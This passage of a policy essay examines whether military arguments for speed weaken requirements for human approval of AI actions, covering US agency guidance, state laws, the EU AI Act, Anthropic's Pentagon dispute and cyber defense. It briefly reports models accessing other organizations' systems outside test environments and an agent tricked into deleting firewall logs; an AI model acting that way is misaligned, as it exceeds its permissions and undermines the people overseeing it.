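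That is doubtful in a typical hiring round. Imagine that 300 people apply for a job and the AI recommends 15. A personnel officer reads those 15 files closely and chooses one applicant. Nobody reads the other 285 files, so those applicants are rejected solely on the AI's ranking. If the agency classes the system as not high-impact, it also does not have to test the system for errors that would wrongly exclude them.

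Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, found the guidance useful overall because it gave agencies clear instructions. But he objected that an AI assessment can strongly influence who gets a job without being subject to the safeguards. He believed many agencies already reason that a tool cannot be high-impact unless it makes the decision directly.

OPM's official reasons were efficiency and the quality of hiring, and its chief information officer wanted to help "overly cautious" agencies. In its reported argument, OPM did not cite China or war. The memo weakened oversight of the software but gave agencies more reason to keep a person approving its work, because a real human review exempts a system from the other requirements.

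### Homeland Security and Agriculture

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) went further with an AI directive that took effect in September 2026. The department's chief AI officer can waive any requirement in the directive, including the list of prohibited uses, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, complained that these waivers need no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date. The National Archives was much stricter, allowing waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

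The clause resembles the waiver power that Hegseth had given the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board eight months earlier. DHS also does security work, including border control, where Khlaaf and Myers West feared that military standards would spread. But FedScoop reports no official reason for the clause and no connection to the Pentagon, so its cause is unknown. On the available evidence, the clause weakens civilian safeguards, although the DHS officer's waivers must still be consistent with government-wide policy, including M-25-21.

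At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" because the government no longer had the staff or contractors to do it (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI tools to "do the work, and then report back to us", which would replace authorization with later review.

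Rojas's conditions were that the agents have minimal privileges and that the agency have a good risk framework and continuously monitor its networks. He cited China and Russia as a reason to regulate AI so that people could use it safely. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, also started from the threat AI poses to security and concluded that humans should stay in the loop.

These were conference remarks, and neither man was announcing a rule. But Rojas came closer than any official in the OMB and OPM documents to proposing that civilian AI agents act without approval, and he cited budget cuts as the reason.

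### State laws that require human review

M-24-10 and M-25-21 bind only federal agencies. The closest American counterparts for businesses are state laws, a few of which require a person to authorize particular decisions.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or changing care on the ground of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must decide whether care is medically necessary. Arizona passed a similar law on insurers' refusals in 2025. An Illinois law from the same year prohibits licensed therapists from using AI-generated treatment plans they have not reviewed and approved. Each law requires a professional to make or approve a decision that could seriously harm someone.

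Other state laws give people a right to human review after the decision. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, let people appeal adverse decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing, with review by a person where technically feasible. It did not require a person to authorize the decision beforehand, so an applicant whom an algorithm turned down for an apartment could win the appeal after the apartment had been rented to someone else.

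California's privacy regulator took a third approach in rules it completed in September 2025. Its requirements for automated decisions apply when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A business can therefore avoid the requirements by having a person meaningfully make the decision. As with OPM's guidance, much depends on what "meaningfully" means, but California's test is part of a binding rule.

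Colorado's legislature postponed its law from February to June 2026, and California's regulator narrowed its earlier drafts. The main arguments in both states were about the cost and difficulty of compliance. These retreats are better evidence of commercial pressure than of military influence, though companies in both debates also warned that regulation would hold back American innovation.

### Federal pressure on the states

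The federal government brought international rivalry into this debate. The AI Action Plan had recommended that agencies withhold AI-related funds from states whose rules they considered burdensome, while leaving room for "prudent" state laws. On 11 December 2025, Trump went further, signing an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to list the most onerous ones, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws.

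The order's stated reason was that the United States is in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and that its companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win. This comes close to successful securitization by Floyd's test. The order is also the strongest evidence in American civilian policy for the erosion claim, because it singled out Colorado's law, which contained a right to human review.

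But the order criticized Colorado for its ban on "algorithmic discrimination," which it said might force AI models to give false results, and not for requiring human review. The human review requirement would still be lost if a court struck down the whole law. The order could not repeal a state law by itself, and its proposal for federal legislation was to spare state laws in certain areas, including child safety and state governments' own use of AI.

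The race argument in the order is also about adoption and innovation. A race with adversaries does not imply that an insurer should refuse surgery without consulting a doctor. That conclusion would require evidence that such checks slow American companies enough to affect the race, and the order contains no attempt to measure this. A state that repealed a human review requirement and cited competition with China would be a more direct sign of erosion of human oversight.

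Congress has been less willing to override the states. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In June 2026, the office of Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a new proposal, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), as a discussion draft with no legal force.

The draft's definition of AI includes systems that perform tasks "without significant human oversight". The same phrase appears in the defense authorization act for 2019, and the Executive Office of the President took the definition in M-25-21 from that act, so a civilian rule clearly borrowed this wording from a defense law. The wording brings unsupervised systems within the rules, and OMB added that the definition covers systems with and without human oversight. The definition does not settle whether anyone has to approve what those systems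 do.

### The White House accord and standards for agents

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The signers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. The accord calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as follows:

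1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

All four layers supervise the company and its models, and none requires a person to approve an agent's actions. The closest provision is in the first layer, under which companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. That would cover an agent that breaks into a supplier's server, but not one that pays the supplier $40,000 through the proper channel without asking, because that access was intended.

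The provision on hacking followed several incidents in which models reached systems outside their test environments. Anthropic alone had reported four cases of unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The administration and the industry responded to these accidents by agreeing on more oversight, despite prominent talk of an AI race at the time.

The commitment is fairly soft. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as pressing ahead and self-policing. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reads it as a sign that the United States will stay with self-regulation. The text leaves open the possibility of later laws. It does not mention approval duties, but it did not remove any, so the omission does not weaken oversight requirements.

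Federal work on agent standards is at an earlier stage. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency that develops technical standards, started an initiative on AI agents in early 2026. A related concept paper covers agents' identity and authorization. In computer security, authorization usually means the permissions a program holds, such as the right to open a payroll database. A manager who grants an agent that permission in January has authorized its access but has not approved a particular payment it makes in June. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

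### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has written human oversight into a general law. Article 14 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to "high-risk" AI, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education and essential public services. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

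- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly requires that people be able to intervene, and how much they must do depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context. For example, a recruiter who uses AI to screen job applications must be able to overrule a rejection, but does not have to approve every rejection before the applicant receives it.

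The one clear exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This is human authorization in the strict sense, and it is the act's strictest approval rule. Most human-in-the-loop rules require only one person. The act allows EU or national law to lift the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, the civilian work that most resembles national security, where lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate.

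European law protects applicants and claimants from AI much better than it protects a company from its own software. An agent that only pays a company's suppliers would normally not be high-risk, so Article 14 would not apply to it. The same is true of most of the work that businesses give to agents.

The act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. EU legislators' legal reasons for this exclusion were that national security is the responsibility of the member states and that international law is a more suitable framework for the use of force. A company can therefore sell an army a targeting system without complying with Article 14. If anyone later uses the system for civilian purposes, such as policing, the act applies.

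The legislators wrote the confinement claim into law by letting armies follow different rules without lowering the civilian ones. This also weakens the argument that military practice must set the civilian standard. A law can keep military and civilian rules separate even when the software is the same, as long as regulators can tell military use from civilian use and enforce the difference.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission said that technical standards were not ready and that companies needed simpler, cheaper rules. It also wanted European industry to compete better with economic rivals. It did not propose deleting Article 14 or argue that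 people are too slow to oversee machines. During a delay, however, applicants whom an unsupervised system wrongly rejects cannot rely on the article.

### Singapore's advice on agents

Article 14 was written largely for systems that produce a score or recommendation. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority addressed agents directly in January 2026 with its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework advises organizations to limit in advance what an agent can access and do, and to set checkpoints where a person must approve the next step, particularly before high-stakes or hard-to-reverse actions such as deleting data or making a payment.

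A company that followed this advice might let its invoice agent read orders and prepare payments on its own but require a manager to approve the transfer. This resembles the distinction between reversible and irreversible actions in The Cipher Brief's military article, although the Singaporean authority was concerned with ordinary business risk. The authority also warned about automation bias.

The framework is voluntary, but of the rules and guidance for civilian agents discussed here, it is the most specific about when a person should approve an action. Singapore wants to attract AI businesses and promotes the framework as a way to adopt agents with confidence. A government can evidently want faster adoption and still recommend that an agent wait for approval before it spends money.

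## Government contracts as a route from defense to civilian use

Suppliers of AI also set conditions on how customers use it, and a government with a large budget can negotiate their removal without passing a law. The companies that supply the Pentagon sell much the same general-purpose models to benefits offices, hospitals and shops. A civilian agency could copy a term from a Pentagon contract, or a supplier could offer every customer the same terms because it finds that cheaper than keeping two sets.

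### The "any lawful use" clause

Customers of an AI supplier agree to its usage policy, which can forbid legal uses of its models. In his January 2026 strategy for the Department of War, Hegseth ordered the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave its head of acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the government use a supplier's AI for any legal purpose, even one that the usage policy forbids.

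The clause leaves the law and the Pentagon's rules in place, including Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, and it does not require anyone to stop approving an AI system's actions. It could still affect human authorization, because the law seldom requires a person to approve a particular action. For example, a supplier's policy might forbid its agent to pay more than $10,000 without a manager's approval. If no law or department rule requires that approval, paying without it is a lawful use, and the clause overrides the supplier's policy. The supply office may still choose to require the manager's approval.

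Hegseth placed the clause under a heading about "Responsible AI", next to an order against models with ideological "tuning" and well after the passage headed "Speed Wins". The clause is about who decides which uses are acceptable, and he did not justify it by speed. Pentagon officials made the argument about time later, when they had to explain why one supplier's conditions were dangerous.

### Anthropic's two limits

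That supplier was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for defense work were already looser than its commercial terms. They allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

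In the fall of 2025, the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for its whole workforce. The department asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Starting in December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

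Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which excludes a company from sensitive defense systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that a company endangers national security, while using the Act implies that the company is essential to it.

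Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

OpenAI, a rival, announced its own Pentagon deal at about the time of the break, and in May the Pentagon gave more suppliers access to its classified networks. With more companies to choose from, the Pentagon loses less when one refuses a term, so each supplier has less bargaining power. But having more suppliers also makes it harder to argue that a single company's refusal can stop a military operation.

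Within days of Trump's order, the Treasury and the Office of Personnel Management cut off Claude, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize a Claude model. None of these agencies runs autonomous weapons, but a disagreement about military uses determined which AI their staff could use, without any new law. However, the court's account of the facts does not mention any change in what their staff had to approve.

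### Who decides on lawful uses

The Pentagon's case against supplier limits went roughly like this:

1. Elected leaders answer to voters for what the armed forces do, and the law sets the limits.
2. A supplier that prohibits a lawful use puts its own judgment in place of theirs.
3. A supplier can also change how its model behaves, so its prohibition might take effect during an operation.
4. The department should therefore buy only from suppliers that leave lawful uses to the government.

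Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, made the point more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer argued that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that commanders can't be sure a mission-critical system will work if its supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

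The third step adds time pressure. Michael wrote that Anthropic had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that he was referring to a meeting on 4 December 2025, at which Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An officer with ten seconds to stop a missile cannot make that call. But the department could have negotiated exceptions for missile defense in advance. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, also found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond its usage policy.

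Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael said the question raised concern that the company might disable its software. Amodei had told the department before the sanctions that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to prevent it.

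Amodei accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake would be. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The reliability argument is the stronger of Amodei's two arguments, because a manufacturer knows a good deal about how its product fails, but the argument will weaken as models improve. The surveillance argument could hold for much longer, but it is harder for a company to make, because whether a surveillance law is out of date is a political question, and legislators are the obvious people to settle it.

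The Pentagon's case is weak where it moves from refusing a contract to punishing the company. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from. If so, he could solve the problem by buying from one of them. The argument about elected government supports ending Anthropic's contract much better than it supports barring a defense contractor from using Claude for its payroll.

### Two statutes and two rulings

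Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes. Challenges to the two designations go to different courts, so the company sued in both on 9 March. Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures that month, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

The statute in Lin's case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin, a judge on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, found that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism. The evidence included an email Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal. Lin also found that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The company therefore had no technical means to enforce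 its usage policy, which was a contractual promise.

The government changed its argument when faced with this evidence. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might switch off Claude during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk that a future version might contain harmful changes. That risk is real, but the department tests each new version before using it, so it has much more time to respond than an officer in combat.

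The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the other case and in April refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The court wrote that Anthropic's refusal to authorize the two uses had prompted the designation, in an order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026). The judges weighed financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

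On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The 2018 statute in this case covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that such manipulation requires no bad motive. Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot use old versions forever. Katsas also addressed the military worry about timing. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

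Under Katsas's reading, nearly any AI company could meet the definition if the secretary found its contract terms too restrictive, because they all shape their models through training. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, expected Anthropic's replacement to face the same choice between agreeing and being branded a threat. She thought Congress had aimed the statute at deceptive and subversive acts, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling undermines suppliers' freedom to set commercial terms.

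The two courts also disagreed about urgency. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the need to act quickly let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic first and hear its objections afterwards. Lin found that the government had shown no urgency that justified acting without a prior hearing. In the D.C. Circuit case, a military argument for speed therefore overrode a company's right to be heard before a government decision, which is a different check from requiring a person to approve an AI system's action.

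On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation under the 2018 statute stands, while Lin's ruling blocks the other designation, as well as Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company.

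### The contract provisions of NSPM-11

Trump wrote part of the Pentagon's position into NSPM-11 in June, while both cases were pending. The White House told national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which a mission depends, or prevent its use. A company also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

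This rule requires a human to approve changes to the software, but not the actions the software takes. It could also slow the department's adoption of the newest models, which Hegseth wants within 30 days of release, because someone has to approve each material change.

A ban on remote shutdown protects commanders from a supplier that changes its mind, but it also prevents the supplier from stopping a faulty agent. Suppose a supplier discovers at 6 p.m. on a Friday that a flaw in its agent is sending $10,000 an hour to the wrong accounts. If the supplier can disable the agent, the loss stops almost at once. If it has to wait until an official returns at 8 a.m. on Monday, the agency loses $620,000 over 62 hours. The agency can avoid this by keeping someone on duty who can stop the agent, so the ban makes the government's own oversight more important.

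NSPM-11 also directs agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. This includes companies that work only as subcontractors. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them, and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days.

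Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Officials will probably use it that way, though the text is less definite. The policies do not include the phrase "any lawful use". They do ban unlawful surveillance, so under the text a supplier that repeatedly helped an agency spy on Americans illegally would also be at risk. A single refusal to sign a contract is unlikely to count as a repeated pattern.

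These provisions cover contracts for national security systems, so they would affect civilian customers only indirectly, for example if a supplier that feared losing defense work loosened its terms for everyone. Suppliers can face heavy financial pressure. Lin accepted Anthropic's estimate that reinstating all the government's measures would cut the company's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of its Pentagon agreement.

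### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the government use, tried a more direct route. On 6 March 2026, three days after Hegseth signed the designation, it published a draft AI clause for its main catalog of suppliers. The draft would have licensed the government to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" throughout the contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It would have covered both companies that sold AI to the government and those that only used it to perform a contract, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*.

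The resemblance to Hegseth's clause is unlikely to be a coincidence, since his order came two months earlier and used almost the same words. GSA had also publicly taken Trump's side on 27 February, when it removed Anthropic's models from its AI platform. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* presents the draft as following the government's "very public breakup" with the company. However, the draft's title dates it to February 2026, so GSA may have started work on it before the dispute peaked. No known memo or official links the two texts.

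Companies objected strongly. GSA postponed the clause until a later update of the catalog and extended the comment period to 3 April, as GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported. On 17 June, GSA published a much narrower version.

| Subject | Draft of March 2026 | Revision of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's right to use the AI | "Any lawful Government purpose" | Only the purposes and scope of the particular contract, with the product's commercially available features |
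| Contracts covered | Any contract for AI capabilities | Those in which a large language model processes government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental use |
| Foreign AI | A ban | A duty to make the most use of models from US companies |
| "Unbiased AI" | Required, with no chance to correct a breach before termination | Still required, but with written notice and time to correct a breach |
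| Trade secrets | No express protection | No duty to disclose source code or model weights |

*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) described the revision on 20 July, when it was still a proposal open for comment until early August. The revision had already dropped the term closest to the Pentagon's.

The change to the government's license matters most for human approval. Suppose a supplier sells an agent that always asks a person for approval before it transfers money, and the supplier's terms forbid customers to bypass that step. Under the March draft, an agency could have argued that paying without approval was a lawful government purpose and that the supplier had to allow it. Under the June version, the agency gets the features that the supplier sells commercially, including the approval request. As Crowell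 & Moring describes them, neither version requires a person to approve an AI system's actions or removes a duty to get that approval. The OMB rules on high-impact AI apply under either version.

The companies that objected to the military term did so largely for commercial reasons, to protect their intellectual property and limit their liability, but they also preserved their right to set conditions on use. This suggests that companies will not always prefer fewer checks just because customers find them tedious.

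The surviving requirement for "unbiased AI" comes from a July 2025 executive order on AI purchases across the federal government. It resembles Hegseth's order against ideological "tuning" but predates his strategy by six months.

### Supplier limits and user approval

No public case has emerged of a supplier relaxing approval requirements in a civilian product because of the "any lawful use" clause, the Anthropic dispute or NSPM-11. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, because the court rulings and law firms' alerts concern the government's rights against suppliers, and nobody appears to have compared suppliers' civilian products before and after their defense deals.

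A supplier can change its usage policy without changing who approves an agent's actions. It could drop the policy while a customer's finance manager still approves every payment, or enforce a strict policy against fraud and weapons while customers let agents spend money without approval. Michael's objection to "an approval role" was to approval by Anthropic. His argument is not a reason to remove an officer's approval, and someone who believes that elected leaders should control the armed forces might well want more approval by officers.

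Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons partly narrows this difference, because it was a supplier's condition that would have kept people involved in decisions to kill. Without it, human involvement depends on the law and on Directive 3000.09, which does not require a person to approve each target. The "any lawful use" clause therefore removes one protection for human authorization within defense. A civilian equivalent would be a supplier dropping a contract term that requires a person's approval before an agent moves money or deletes records.

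A company can keep defense and civilian terms apart, as Anthropic has done. It loosened its policy for the Pentagon while keeping a stricter one for commercial customers, and it built separate models, called Claude Gov, for national security users. The commercial version has safeguards that can sometimes intervene when they detect harmful activity, but the monitoring on Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

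There have been small exceptions to this separation. In August 2025 Anthropic and GSA announced an agreement to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government, including civilian offices. That year the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial model it was using refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. Both cases came before Hegseth's clause and gave civilian officials access to AI with fewer supplier restrictions. The CDC case had an ordinary explanation, since a disease agency has good reason to ask about dangerous pathogens. Neither case involved an agent acting without its user's approval.

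## Cyber defense as a civilian case for acting at machine speed

Protecting a hospital's computer network, unlike most civilian tasks, involves an opponent. Criminals and foreign intelligence services attack hospitals, banks and water utilities with automated tools, and a security officer who takes ten minutes to approve a response may be in much the same position as a naval officer facing a missile. The military argument for speed may therefore be correct for cyber defense, whether or not anyone borrowed it from the military. If a hospital lets software disconnect infected computers without human approval because infections spread quickly, its decision is poor evidence for the erosion claim.

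### The argument in full

Federal News Network's *The cyber strategy for America* (2026), a commentary on federal cybersecurity, gives the argument in its usual short form: adversaries attack "at machine speed", so agencies "must fight AI with AI". A complete version needs more steps:

1. An automated attack can do serious damage before a person can respond.
2. During such an attack, waiting for approval costs more than acting on a false alarm.
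3. The defender can undo a defensive action that turns out to be wrong.
4. Software should therefore take defensive actions without waiting for approval.

The conclusion does not require an AI agent. A fixed rule such as "disconnect any computer that suddenly encrypts hundreds of files" also works at machine speed, and the hospital's staff can read it in advance. An agent that chooses its own response may handle an unfamiliar attack better, but its behavior is harder to predict.

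### How fast attacks move

Attackers enter a network through an opening such as a software flaw, then spread from computer to computer. Defenders usually have days to repair a known flaw. In June 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian federal networks, gave agencies three days to fix the most dangerous ones. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, these are flaws on publicly exposed systems that attackers are already exploiting, can exploit automatically and can use to take control. Earlier deadlines were about two weeks, according to Automox, a company that sells patching software. Automox reports that CISA shortened them because it worries AI will reduce the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. Three days is tight for a large agency, but it leaves time for a person to approve each patch.

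McAfee (2026), in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*, quotes a more alarming figure from the journalist Nicole Perlroth, who wrote that the "mean time to exploit" a flaw has fallen to minus seven days. This means that attackers start, on average, about a week before a patch exists. If the figure is right, even instant patching would come too late to stop the first attackers, and a hospital would have to limit the damage once they were inside.

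The claim that people are too slow is much stronger for containing an attack than for patching, because minutes matter while an attack is spreading. If malicious software locks another computer every 20 seconds, it will lock 45 more while an analyst takes 15 minutes to investigate and approve a response. A rural hospital with no security staff at night might lose every computer it owns before anyone arrives in the morning.

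### A laptop and a hospital network

Whether delay does more harm than error depends on the action. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is correct, *D* the extra harm from waiting when the alert is correct, and *E* the harm from acting on a false alarm. If a person would reach the right answer after the delay, acting at once does less harm on average when *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *E*.

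In a hypothetical case, a hospital receives two security alerts, each with a 60% chance of being correct. One concerns an office laptop, which the software can cut off from the network. The other concerns a suspected attack across several departments, and the proposed response is to shut down the whole network.

| | Isolate the laptop | Shut down the network |
|---|---|---|
| Extra damage from a 15-minute delay (*D*) | $22,500 | $300,000 |
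| Cost of a false alarm (*E*) | $100 | $2,000,000 |
| Average cost of waiting | $13,500 | $180,000 |
| Average cost of acting at once | $40 | $800,000 |

The hospital should let the software isolate the laptop without approval, even if only one alert in 100 is correct, because waiting would cost $225 on average and acting would cost $99. But the hospital should keep human approval for the shutdown unless the alerts are at least 87% reliable, and arguably even then, because the dollar figures leave out harm to patients. During a shutdown, doctors may lose access to test results and medication records, and the hospital may have to turn ambulances away. An administrator can also find out whether surgeons are in the middle of an operation, information the security software probably doesn't have.

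Requiring approval for the shutdown only works if someone is available to give it. A hospital that requires an administrator's consent but has nobody on call at night has in effect ruled out a shutdown during those hours. It could prepare smaller steps for those hours, such as disconnecting the office computers from the internet while leaving the wards connected.

The laptop rule needs its own limits. The software should not be allowed to disconnect a laptop that displays a patient's vital signs. Isolating 400 laptops one by one amounts to shutting down much of the network, and an attacker who could fake signs of infection might get the software to do this. The hospital could let the software isolate up to ten machines an hour and require approval for any more.

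Under this arrangement, no human authorizes the specific decision to isolate the laptop. Someone approved the rule beforehand, much as senior Pentagon officials approve a type of autonomous weapon. Staff still provide oversight by watching the alerts and reconnecting machines.

### Which defensive actions can be undone

Reconnecting a laptop is easy, but many defensive actions are harder to reverse. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes an agent with permission to install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting logs that might have exposed an intruder.

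Recovery can also destroy data. If a hospital restores its records from last night's backup, it may overwrite everything doctors entered today. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) therefore recommends human approval for restoring systems and rolling back data.

Disrupting an attacker's own network is even riskier. Attackers often work through computers they have hijacked, so a mistaken counterattack could disable a server belonging to a school or another hospital, and the defender might not be able to repair the damage.

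### White House policy on cyber defense

The 2025 AI Action Plan noted that many owners of critical infrastructure have little money and recommended AI-enabled defensive tools to help them keep up with attackers. It also proposed a center for sharing information about AI-related threats. Neither recommendation addressed whether a tool should act before a person approves the action.

*President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, which the White House released in March 2026, comes closer to the military argument. It promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" as a secure way to expand both network defense and the disruption of attackers. "Rapidly" describes the speed of adoption, and "speed and scale" elsewhere in the strategy describes cooperation with industry and universities. The strategy does not use the words "machine speed", so Federal News Network's commentary made a stronger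 claim about decision speed than the White House did.

Two features of the strategy could still encourage people to drop human approval. The White House put defending one's own network and disrupting someone else's in the same sentence, although mistakes made in disrupting a network are much harder to undo. It also complained of a "costly checklist that delays preparedness, action, and response". The complaint was about regulation, but a utility that wanted to drop an approval step could easily describe that step as part of the checklist.

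On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Department of Homeland Security 30 days to issue directives that would speed up the defense of civilian federal systems and widen access to security tools. Trump named rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the intended users of these tools. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse with industry to find flaws and coordinate patch distribution.

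The order also allows for a delay, since developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to models with advanced hacking abilities before other trusted partners receive them, under a voluntary framework. Trump did not address whether the defensive tools may act without approval. This could matter more to a small hospital than access to the tools, because the supplier's default setting might determine whether they wait for approval.

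### Guidance from the cybersecurity agencies

Security agencies have been much more specific about approval. In their joint guidance, the six agencies advise organizations to prevent agents from taking high-impact actions without a person's prior approval. Their examples of actions that need approval include resetting systems, sending data out of a network and deleting critical records. They want the people who design or run a system, not the agent, to decide when approval is necessary.

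They recommend automatic action mainly against the agents themselves. For example, if an agent starts behaving unexpectedly, software should restrict its permissions without waiting for anyone. The reasoning is the same as for isolating a laptop, because the restriction is usually easy to reverse.

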